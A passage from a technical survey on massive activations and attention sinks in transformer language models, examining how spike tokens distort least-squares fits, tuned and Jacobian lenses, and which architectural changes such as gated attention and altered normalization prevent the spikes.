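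This second measurement doesn't separate the explanations, because subtracting $X$ also removes most of the spike. If a layer changes the spike by between 0.1% and 1%, the first token's squared length in $Y - X$ is between about 9 and 880, instead of 8.8 million. The scores could fall because the ordinary tokens now have a noticeable effect on them. At the layers where the spike appears or disappears, $Y - X$ still contains the full spike, so those scores remain hard to interpret.

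The team also found that a few tokens in OPT-1.3B had much larger errors than the rest. They suggest that rare features trigger strongly nonlinear processing there. But they measured absolute error, which can be large for a token with a very long vector even when the relative error is small. Dividing each error by the length of the token's vector would show which explanation is right.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) later used the same score in *LLM-Microscope*. They fitted one linear map per layer to centred and normalized data, then used its error at each token to measure nonlinearity. They also don't mention excluding any tokens. Errors tended to be smaller at tokens whose vectors let a second model reconstruct the preceding text more accurately. The correlation was 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.48 in OPT-6.7B, but only 0.15 in Mistral-7B and 0.05 in Llama 3 8B. Mistral and Llama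 3 have spikes that appear early and dominate many layers, which might make the errors at ordinary tokens less informative. However, the correlation was 0.37 in Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

*MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the score to models that take both text and images as input. It centres and scores text and image tokens separately, which at least prevents a spike at a text token from inflating the score for images.

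Squared-error fits are also common for other purposes. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) uses ridge regression to map each layer's activations to the input embeddings and to the final layer. It concludes that the first layer sharply rotates the activations towards next-token predictions. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses orthogonal Procrustes fits to align layers before looking for changes in a model's logical state. Any spike tokens in either paper's data would get the same excessive weight.

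### Recomputing the scores

A literature search found no recomputation of the linearity scores without spike tokens. It would be a cheap experiment. One would record many times more tokens than the model has channels, fit a map for each pair of neighbouring layers, and score it on new texts in three ways:

- on all tokens, as in the published work
- on ordinary tokens only, with the same map
- on ordinary tokens only, with a map fitted without spike tokens

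In each case, the variance in the denominator should come only from the tokens being scored. A large drop from the first score to the second would mean the spike had inflated the published value. A third score clearly higher than the second would mean the spike had also made the map worse. The identity matrix should be a baseline for all three scores, because a high score means little if copying the input scores just as high.

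OLMo 2 7B would be a useful control, since its scores should barely change. The scores in other models may also stay high, because the residual connection copies the activations of ordinary tokens too.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens avoids the problem by using a different loss. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, wanted to read a model's provisional next-token prediction at every layer. An earlier method, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to a middle layer. The tuned lens first applies a fitted map:

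$$\text{TunedLens}(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A h + b)$$

Belrose and colleagues train $A$ and $b$ to minimize the difference between the probability distributions predicted by the lens and by the model's final layer, as measured by KL divergence.

Each token contributes one prediction to this loss, regardless of its vector's length. The training texts were chunks of 2,048 tokens, and no excluded positions are mentioned, so the first token supplies about 0.05% of the terms. The final normalization also removes most of the effect of a vector's length.

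Outlier dimensions affect comparisons between layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The covariance seems to change abruptly at that layer, but it changes gradually through the model when these two dimensions are excluded.

Lenses also transferred less well from layers with the two dimensions to layers without them than the other way around. The dimensions probably matter at ordinary tokens too, because if they were large only at the first token, they would barely affect an average over 2,048 predictions.

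The lens reads each token separately, so, like least-squares maps, it misses how a change at one token affects later tokens. In Pythia-410m, Belrose and colleagues replaced the activations along one direction at a time with their average over the dataset, at every position. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. A spike direction is likely to be an exception. Its average over all tokens is far below its value at the first token, so this edit nearly deletes the spike. The lens would misread only the first token, but attention could spread the damage to every later token in the model. A few such exceptions would barely lower a correlation over hundreds of directions.

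### Remedies and what they hide

The simplest remedy is to leave spike tokens out. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) does this when measuring how much of each layer a sparse autoencoder reconstructs, dropping every token whose activation has a squared length more than 20 times the median. Otherwise, fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate the sums of squares, and in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B such tokens account for essentially the whole total. A threshold like this is safer than dropping only the first position, because it also catches spikes at full stops and newlines.

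Dropping spike tokens from the fit doesn't remove them from the model. Ordinary tokens still attend to them and receive a nearly constant vector, which becomes part of the fitted constant term $b$. The map can therefore score well on ordinary tokens, but its predictions would fail if someone deleted the spike, because $b$ depends on it.

Standardizing subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity, including in late layers where quality had seemed to drop sharply. In the 100-token example, standardizing reduces the largest activation from 2,557 to about 10. The two spike channels then contribute about 200 to the first token's squared length, while the average squared length of a token is 4,096.

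Standardizing also shrinks whatever ordinary tokens store in the spike channels. The largest channel has a standard deviation of about 254, so an ordinary value of 0.4 becomes 0.0016. Meanwhile, tiny variations in an unimportant channel are scaled up until that channel counts as much as any other. In an unrestricted least-squares fit, standardizing changes how the score weights the channels, but not the predictions once they are converted back to the original units. In ridge and Procrustes fits, it changes the map as well.

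Clipping limits extreme values without dropping any tokens. When measuring similarity between positions, Cagnetta and Acevedo clipped each layer's values at the 5th and 95th percentiles within each text, and repeated the measurements without clipping as a check. Clipping at these levels changes about a tenth of all values, most of which are unrelated to the spikes.

We can also judge a map by its effect on the model's predictions. Razzhigaev and colleagues replaced some of the most linear layers with linear approximations, then trained the approximations further to imitate the original layers. This raised perplexity on WikiText less than removing the layers did. The result is better evidence that a linear map can do some of a layer's work than the linearity score is, but because of the extra training, it doesn't test the original least-squares map.

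Prediction-based scores can also hide errors, because later layers may correct a poor approximation or be unaffected by it. The scores also measure performance only on the inputs tested. A map that copies the spike could score well on ordinary text and still be useless for predicting what happens when the spike is removed. Testing this would require deleting the spike from the input to both the real layer and its linear replacement, then comparing the resulting predictions.

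## What the spikes do to Jacobian-based models

Least-squares maps overweight spike tokens because those tokens have very long vectors. A Jacobian avoids this problem, since a long vector doesn't make the slope at that vector steeper. The slope at a spike token is nearly zero, because after RMSNorm, small changes to the spike barely affect the next block's input. A model built from derivatives therefore assigns the spike almost no effect, and its predictions fail when someone deletes the spike.

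How a Jacobian-based model fails depends on which derivatives it uses. Some models use the exact Jacobian of each layer, others use a Jacobian computed with parts of the network held constant, and the Jacobian lens averages exact Jacobians over many texts.

### Exact Jacobians of single layers

In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, normalization makes a block respond about a hundred times less to a small change at the first token than at an ordinary token. The exact Jacobian at the first token is therefore much closer to the identity matrix, which copies a small change to the output.

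The linear model is correct for small changes to a spike but badly wrong when the spike is removed, most visibly at the step-down block. Suppose a spike of 2,557 enters this block and the block adds −2,557, leaving zero. Halving the spike first hardly changes the normalized input, so the block still subtracts 2,557 and leaves about −1,280, as the exact Jacobian predicts. If the spike is removed completely, the input no longer points in the direction that triggers the block, and the block subtracts almost nothing. The linear model still subtracts the full amount, so it predicts a spike of −2,557 where the real model has none.

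Fernando and Guitchounts used exact Jacobians to study how whole models transmit small changes. For 1,000 passages from WikiText, they recorded the residual stream vector at the last token and computed each layer's Jacobian there. They then calculated each Jacobian's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. In layers 0 to 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, the condition number was about a million, so these layers stretch some directions about a million times more than others. It fell to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, then rose to between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31.

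To follow a change through the whole model, they multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and measured the product's effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Gemma 4 E4B reached 5.9 over its 42 layers. Training produces most of this collapse, since the effective rank of OLMo 3 7B fell from about 326 with random weights to 42 at the end of pretraining.

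A low effective rank shows that a few directions dominate the output, but the other directions can still survive, because the formula squares the singular values. For example, a map that multiplies one direction by 1,000 and copies the other 4,095 unchanged loses nothing, yet its effective rank is 1.06. Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive is therefore too strong.

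The way they computed the Jacobians matters more for spikes. They passed each vector through an isolated copy of the layer, as if it were a one-token text. A lone token always gives itself an attention weight of 1. In a real text, the same token might give 70% of its attention to the first token and 10% to itself. The isolated layer would then overstate the path through the token's own value vector by a factor of ten. It would also leave out the nearly constant vector the token receives from the sink, and any shift of attention towards or away from the sink. These Jacobians therefore can't show how a model depends on its spike token.

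Isolation might make an ordinary token behave like a first token. In LLaMA2-7B, cutting a token off from everything before it turned it into an attention sink, so an isolated step-up block could produce a spike that the real model wouldn't. But this can't be the main reason for the large condition numbers, because they occur in five early layers and twelve late ones, while a spike usually appears in one or two layers.

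### Detached Jacobians

A different approach gives a linear map that reproduces the model's whole output and not just changes to it. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs the model on an input $x^*$ and holds three things constant at their values for that input: the divisor in each normalization, the gate in each feed-forward block, and the attention weights. For a Llama model, the three operations become

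$$\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x^*)}, \qquad \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x^*) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \sum_j a_{ij}(x^*)\,W_V\,x_j$$

Each expression is linear in $x$, so the whole model becomes linear in the lookup vectors of its tokens. Its derivative, the detached Jacobian, has one matrix $J_j^{+}$ per token. The products $J_j^{+} x_j^*$ sum to the model's final vector.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden reconstructed the output of several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, measured as the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output. In 16-bit arithmetic the error was about $10^{-3}$. The reconstruction is exact by construction, so these errors come from rounding and don't measure how well it works for other inputs. Golden states that the match holds only at the original input, not in its neighbourhood.

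The exact Jacobian failed the same test, as expected. Stretching a vector leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, so multiplying RMSNorm's exact Jacobian by its input gives zero. An exact Jacobian only describes how the output changes, so the original output has to be added as a constant term. A detached Jacobian avoids this extra term, but its slopes are wrong.

At a spike token, the errors of the two maps are almost opposite. The table shows both maps for the earlier example, in which one spike of 2,557 raises the root mean square from 0.4 to 40 and an ordinary channel has a value of 0.2. The last two rows show the spike channel after an idealized step-down block that responds only to the spike.

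| Value and edit | Real network | Exact Jacobian | Detached Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized spike, spike halved | 63.99 | 63.99 | 32.0 |
| Normalized spike, spike removed | 0 | 63.99 | 0 |
| Ordinary channel, spike halved | 0.010 | 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary channel, spike removed | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| After step-down, spike halved | −1,280 | −1,280 | 0 |
| After step-down, spike removed | 0 | −2,557 | 0 |

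The detached map's output is proportional to its input, so it correctly sends a removed spike to zero but wrongly predicts that halving the spike will halve the normalized value. Because its divisor was frozen with the spike present, it also leaves the ordinary channel at 0.005 after the spike is removed, when the real value rises a hundredfold to 0.5.

The step-up block shows a milder version of the problem. Its output grows roughly with the square of the input's component along the trigger direction, so a 10% drop in that component shrinks the spike by about 19%. A linear estimate using the exact slope gives a 20% drop, while the detached map gives 10% because it holds the gate constant and varies only the up-projection.

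Freezing the attention weights adds an error at every later token. Li's clamp almost completely removed the attention sink in Llama 3 8B, but a detached Jacobian computed before the clamp would still give the sink token its original share of attention.

This also affects how to read Golden's decomposition, which assigns part of the output to each input token. The decomposition treats whatever passes through the sink as a linear function of the first token's lookup vector. In the real model, almost any first word produces the same spike, so this contribution barely depends on the word. The decomposition therefore describes one computation correctly but is a poor guide to how the output would change with a different first word.

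### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average Jacobians to find out what a model is disposed to say, now or later in the text. For a source layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers source positions $t$, positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's final normalization and output matrix, which gives a ranked list of tokens. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, these lists often contain concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

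#### An average of slopes

How does an averaged Jacobian differ from a fitted linear map? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_F(h)] = \text{Cov}(F(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares fit, so the two maps agree. For any other distribution, they differ by $\mathbb{E}[\tilde F(h)\,r(h)^\top]$, where $\tilde F$ is $F$ minus its mean and $r$ measures how far the slope of the log-density differs from the Gaussian case. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states are far from Gaussian, partly because of massive activations.

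One spike token is enough to make the two maps very different. In the earlier example, the slope of the spike channel's normalized value against its original value is about 2.5 at ordinary tokens and 0.0000025 at the spike token. With 99 ordinary tokens and one spike token, the average slope is 2.48. Least squares instead fits a line from the ordinary tokens, which are near zero, to the spike token, which has an original value of 2,557 and a normalized value of 64. That line has a slope of 0.025, about a hundredth of the average.

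The averaged Jacobian is clearly better for the ordinary tokens, since each token counts equally regardless of its vector's length. It is much worse at the spike token, where multiplying the average slope by 2,557 gives a normalized value of about 6,330, though the real value can't exceed 64. The lens does this kind of multiplication because it applies $J_\ell$ to the whole activation rather than to a small change. At a spike token, the result should depend almost entirely on the columns of $J_\ell$ for the spike channels. The final normalization removes the extra length but keeps the direction, so the lens should list nearly the same tokens for every spike token, whatever the text.

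Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B, curvature and departure from the Gaussian case. Both were smaller for source layers closer to the final layer. But their total error is hard to interpret because it adds a squared prediction error to a squared difference between two matrices.

Ostrow and colleagues raise the more basic problem that an average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged. In their example, every matrix has the same steeply falling singular values but assigns them to a fixed set of directions in a random order, so the average has nearly equal singular values. Averaging over spike tokens and ordinary tokens causes the same problem in practice, because it produces a slope that neither kind of token has.

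#### The positions left out

The pseudocode from Gurnee and colleagues averages over all positions, but several later studies leave out the first 16. Ostrow and colleagues do so because these positions hold attention-sink activations, and a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, gives the same reason. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe leaving out the first 16 as part of the reference recipe for fitting the lens. That recipe also drops the last position and excludes the same positions as both sources and targets, so 111 of the 128 positions remain. The excluded tokens stay in the text, so later tokens can still attend to them.

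The theory from Ostrow and colleagues suggests another reason to exclude the sink. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they write the strength of the lens as a product:

$$\lVert J v\rVert = \rho_c(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response, $\rho_\tau$ is its consistency across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is its consistency across contexts. A change at the sink can reach almost every later token through much the same value path in every text, so it could score highly on both kinds of consistency without representing any concept.

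Yan and colleagues may have run into this. They measured how strongly each source position affects each later position in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs dominates. They interpret the source positions that affected many later ones as carriers of important concepts. An attention sink would produce the same pattern, but they don't test for one.

They also rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs and scored each version by counting the combinations of layer and position where one of its top ten tokens named a concept needed for the answer. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20%, and 16.5 with the top 1%. The top 1% of pairs are evidently not the most informative. Sinks could be one reason, though a lens built from so few pairs may also just be noisy.

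Leaving out the first 16 positions doesn't remove every spike token. Some models also have massive activations at full stops, newlines or words such as "of", which can occur anywhere. Gurnee and colleagues considered a rule that would catch some of these by excluding any position whose vector is more than $N$ standard deviations longer than the average in its text.

But one very long vector can make this rule miss another. In a 128-token text with the LLaMA2-7B values used earlier, the first token has a length of about 2,968, the second spike token 933 and each ordinary token 26. The first token raises the standard deviation to about 270, so the second spike token lies only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A threshold of four standard deviations would miss it, although it is 36 times as long as an ordinary token. Cagnetta and Acevedo avoid this problem by comparing each token with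 the median.

#### What changes when they are included

In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first several tokens. The first token is only one of 128 source positions, and normalization shrinks the effect of changes there, so it may have little influence on the average. Anthropic hasn't published the size of this model's activations, so we can't tell from this result how the lens behaves in a model with large spikes.

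Excluding early positions clearly improved the lens in GPT-2 small. One test measured the rank the lens gave to the model's own next token, where lower is better. In the early layers, the average of the median ranks was 8,320 with all positions included, 1,937 without the first 16 and 408 without the first 32. Massive activations can explain only part of this improvement. GPT-2 has them only at the first token, so the improvement from 16 to 32 must have another cause. Early positions also have very little context, which could make their Jacobians unrepresentative.

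Even with its best setting, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which should have suited it better. In GPT-2 medium, it nearly tied with the logit lens in one of 23 layers, with a rank of 221 against 220, and did worse in the others.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* also reports that the unmodified lens performed worse than the logit lens in GPT-2 medium. The test excluded the first 16 positions, so spike tokens in the average can't explain this result. The strongest directions in the averaged Jacobian amplified their inputs about ten times as much as the residual connection did, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian, giving $J + \lambda I$, improved the readout in every layer. At layer 12, the modified lens scored 0.294 on next-token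 prediction, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Some of the post's comparisons used only 32 samples, so this small advantage may not be reliable.

One result suggests that GPT-2's outlier dimensions may cause the failure. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in GPT-2 small's lens selected weights in two of the three spike channels, and the readouts turned into commas and other filler. This shows that the spike channels have large entries, but not that these entries made the full lens fail. Neither test removed the spike channels and recomputed the lens, so the cause is still unknown. Wang and Reid warn that a few coordinates can dominate fitted Jacobians, and their ablation experiments include controls for this.

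The logit lens is also hard to improve on in GPT-2, where Belrose and colleagues noted that it already works reasonably well. And next-token scores don't measure how well the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts, which is its main purpose.

### Eigenvalues over depth

The eigenvalues of a Jacobian seem to offer a simple way to predict what happens over many layers. If one layer multiplies a direction by 0.5, ten such layers should multiply it by about 0.001. This works when every layer acts on the same perpendicular directions, but transformer layers don't. Two small matrices show how badly it can fail:

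$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pair of layers can multiply a change by 100, even though all the eigenvalues of $A$ and $B$ are zero. These eigenvalues therefore don't show whether a change grows or dies out.

Li found that predictions from eigenvalues were wrong by seven to eleven orders of magnitude for products of attention matrices in trained models. Large errors are likely because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, which makes every entry above the diagonal zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, the weights that tokens give to themselves, so they contain no information about how tokens mix.

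Suppose that every token gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 10% to itself and 20% to the few tokens just before it. Setting the first token aside, the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are all 0.1. If they determined how fast a change shrinks, it would shrink by a factor of $10^{12}$ over 12 layers. But a change shared by all the other tokens in a long text keeps 30% of its size at each layer, because each token also receives it from its neighbours. After 12 layers the change is about 500,000 times larger than the eigenvalues suggest, and after 24 layers it would be more than $10^{11}$ times larger. These figures leave out the residual connection and the value matrices.

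Fernando and Guitchounts found a related effect in full layer Jacobians. They separated each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, which is zero only when the eigenvectors are perpendicular. Removing the remainder in Llama 3.1 8B raised the effective rank of the product of all the layers' Jacobians from 7.1 to 45.4 and shrank the product by several orders of magnitude, even though every layer kept its eigenvalues. Eigenvalues can still describe a single layer, but they don't show how a change grows or shrinks across many layers.

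### How well Jacobians work at ordinary tokens

Away from the spikes, a layer's response can be close to linear. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancelled what the previous layer had added to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. When they scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This fits the earlier finding by Jaca and colleagues that small random changes have almost exactly proportional effects in the middle layers.

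Patrawala and colleagues counted a correction whenever the cosine similarity was below −0.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found an average of 12.4 corrections across the layers for newline tokens, but none for the beginning-of-sequence marker. They suggest that the marker needs no processing of context. Its spike may also explain the result, because normalization divides whatever one layer writes at this token by a very large number. The write therefore barely changes the next layer's input, which leaves that layer little to correct.

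Ordinary tokens still depend on the spike through attention, which can make a linear prediction fail for larger changes. For example, a head might give 99% of its attention to the sink and 1% to a relevant word. If a change raises the word's score by 5 without altering the spike, the word's weight rises to 60%. The exact Jacobian predicts only 6%, because the softmax is nearly flat when the sink gets almost all the attention. A detached Jacobian leaves the weight at 1%.

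Gurnee and colleagues tested a version of the lens that holds attention weights constant. It could increase the effect of interventions in Sonnet 4.5 but otherwise gave similar results. So changes in attention may add little to an average over many texts, but they can matter a lot for one edit in one text.

### Separate maps and a stated range

These errors are a reason to treat spike tokens and ordinary tokens separately. One could identify spike tokens by comparing each vector's squared length with the median, then compute Jacobians only for ordinary tokens. The spike tokens should stay in the text so that ordinary tokens still receive their usual contribution from the sink.

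The resulting map is valid only while the spikes keep their original values. The first token's spike does so automatically, since later tokens can't affect it. A spike at a full stop in the middle of a text can change when earlier tokens change, so the full stop's vector has to be held at its original value both when computing the map and when testing it.

Spike tokens need a map of their own, with a limit on how far the spike may change. If an edit leaves a fraction $k$ of the spike, normalization multiplies the ordinary channels by about $1/k$, while the exact Jacobian predicts a factor of $2-k$. The relative error is

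$$1 - k(2-k) = (1-k)^2$$

as long as the remaining spike still dominates the vector's length. Shrinking the spike by 10% gives an error of 1%, and halving it gives an error of 25%. To keep the error below 5%, an edit can change the spike by at most 22%. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B varies by about 5.5% between texts, which causes an error of only 0.3%, so normal variation is well within the range. This limit applies to a single normalization step. Errors in later layers could make the usable range smaller.

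There is no such formula for ordinary tokens, because their boundaries depend on what the later layers have learned. The range has to be measured on the real network by making increasingly large changes in the directions that matter for the intended use. A map meant for steering, for example, needs testing at the steering strengths used in practice. Deleting a spike is outside the range of all these maps, so finding the effect requires running the model without the spike.

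## Which design changes remove the spikes

Deleting the spikes ruins LLaMA2-7B, but this doesn't show that every language model needs them, because LLaMA2-7B learned its other weights with the spikes in place. A model trained with a different design might never develop any. Several groups have trained models whose largest activations are far smaller, and many of these models predict text about as well as standard ones.

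### Why training builds spikes

If massive activations act as an implicit bias, as Sun, Chen and colleagues propose, a model with an explicit learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ in every head shouldn't need them. They trained a GPT-2 in which each head computes

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j + e^{s'_i}\,v'}{\sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s'_i}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is token $i$'s score with token $j$ and $s'_i$ is its score with $k'$. This model developed no massive activations. Adding a learned constant to each head's output had not prevented them, which suggests that the substitute has to compete with real tokens for attention.

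Chen and colleagues start from the gradients that reach the sink token during training. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half their attention. Its value vector then receives 500 times a typical gradient if all the gradients point the same way, and about 16 times if their directions are unrelated. A spike offsets this because RMSNorm shrinks gradients at tokens with long vectors. If that is why spikes form, weakening the gradient in some other way should shrink the spikes and leave the sinks in place.

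To test this, the team introduced V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by $r/(r+C)$, where $r$ is the vector's squared length and $C$ is a learned constant for each head. It mostly affects sink tokens, because they have short value vectors. When $r$ is a tenth of $C$, 9% of the gradient component perpendicular to the value vector gets through, and 26% of the component along it. When $r$ is ten times $C$, at least 91% of each component gets through. In models with 0.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, V-scale clearly shortened the first token's residual stream vector, but the attention sinks remained.

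V-scale also shortens value vectors in the forward computation, which could have caused the result. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used V-scale's derivatives for the gradients but left the forward computation unchanged. The spikes shrank by a similar amount. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this control in the larger model.

Qiu and colleagues instead emphasize outlier-driven rescaling, in which a large value controls the size of the other channels after normalization. If this explanation is right, a model with another way to control that size should develop smaller outliers. They added a small gate after each RMSNorm that multiplies every channel by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the normalized vector. In a model with 2 billion parameters and gated attention, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly,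 from 1.957 to 1.951.

This account may also explain SwiGLU's advantage, which Shazeer left unexplained. Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1, cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. With gates added to the attention and after the normalization, the sigmoid version did slightly better than SwiGLU. However, much of this evidence concerns outlier dimensions, which can remain after the massive activations are gone.

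None of these explanations says how large a spike should become. McClendon and colleagues studied this in their 51-million-parameter model. Weight decay steadily pulls all weights towards zero, while the optimizer, AdamW, pushes up the weights that write to the spike channel. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a large update if it is steady. Growth stops when the push, as a fraction of the weights' size, equals the decay coefficient $\lambda$. If that fraction falls with the spike's magnitude $m$ as $c/m^2$, the peak is at

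$$\frac{c}{m^2} = \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

Quadrupling the decay would halve the peak. The measured peaks scale as $\lambda^{-0.51}$, but the team chose the form $c/m^2$ to match them, so the formula summarizes the result and doesn't independently predict it.

Weight decay limits the spike's growth in these experiments, although the paper's title refers to "weight-decay-driven growth". With no decay, the spike did not peak during the run. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same effect in a 7B model, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4.

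All four explanations could be true at once, since a spike may help both the forward computation and training, and still be large because of the optimizer. The gradient-only control best distinguishes between them. It left the model's forward design unchanged, so any need for a bias or for rescaling should have been as strong as before, yet the spikes shrank. Gradients therefore seem to affect at least the size of the spikes.

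The 7B models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained only on long contexts are harder to reconcile with the gradient explanation. They had few first-token sinks, yet their largest activations reached 42,365. If sinks create the gradient that spikes counteract, models with fewer sinks should have smaller spikes, unless the sinks moved to other early tokens.

### Changing the normalization

In other 7B training runs, the same team changed one part of the design at a time. The gates in the lower half of the table multiply the attention output.

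| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| RMSNorm on block outputs as well | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| RMSNorm on block outputs, but on inputs only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
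| One input-dependent gate for all heads | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |

An RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. In a model with 4,096 channels and no learned scales in these norms, one block can add at most 64 to any channel. Reaching a value of 520 would then take at least nine blocks, whereas a standard step-up block can add thousands at once.

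Output normalization doesn't guarantee small activations, since the Gemma 3 models use it and still have enormous ones. Learned scales can raise the limit on each block's output, and these outputs can add up over many layers.

Activations are smallest when RMSNorm applies only to the inputs of queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as a sign that models build spikes mainly to influence the queries and keys. Activations may also be smaller because a huge value would now enter the value matrices and feed-forward blocks at full size, which would harm the model.

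DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately:

$$y_i = \gamma_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + \beta_i$$

There is no shared denominator, so a large value in one channel can't shrink the others. Its effect on its own channel is also limited, because tanh levels off at 1. The model still has more sinks than any other in the table, so it must mark the first token in some way that doesn't need a spike.

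Qiu and colleagues found DynamicTanh much more harmful. It raised the loss of their 2-billion-parameter model by 0.259, which raises perplexity by about 30%. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Their standard model trained at 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh version diverged at 0.001 and converged only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for both designs, so their comparison wouldn't reveal a benefit of RMSNorm that appears only at high learning rates. Adding gates to the attention and after the tanh narrowed the gap in the smaller model to 0.018.

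### Gating the attention output

An input-dependent gate for each head or channel removes most of the sinks and the spikes, because it lets heads switch off without a sink. Changes to normalization do not remove both, and fixed gates leave most of both in place.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts that in the original experiments on gated attention, gates cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. In the paper's own models, which have about a million parameters each, the gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but any effect on the sink was smaller than the variation between training runs. The gate's average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the original large model, so a model can evidently have gates without learning to close them,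 at least in a short training run.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without gates. The largest activation, averaged over texts and layers, was 11,840 without gates and 87 with them. The gated model still had some large values. Its highest single activation was 378, compared with 17,536 in the ungated model.

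The same researchers found that gating weakens the gradients that reach the first token. Without gates, the first token's value vector in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model received a gradient 25.4 times the average for other tokens. Adding gates reduced this ratio to 5.7. The success of gating therefore fits the bias, gradient and rescaling explanations equally well.

Gating also lets a model work with tighter limits on its activations. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, capping activations at 100 made training fail in the standard model, but with gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

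Together, these runs show that spikes and sinks can occur separately. Changing the normalization can remove the spikes without removing the sinks, and training on long contexts can enlarge the spikes even as it removes most first-token sinks. Peng and colleagues also report a strong sink in a model with much shorter residual stream vectors. But when *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* removed the spike from Llama 3.2 1B, which was already trained, the model lost much of its sink because it had no chance to learn another way to produce one.

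### An experiment in which the outlier returned

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different idea: that spikes exist because the residual stream has to serve both as working memory and as the place where the model keeps its answer. The experiment split the stream in two. Blocks can write to a scratch stream $D$ and erase from it. A protected stream $C$ can only accumulate, and by the end of training the model reads its predictions from $C$ alone. After each block,

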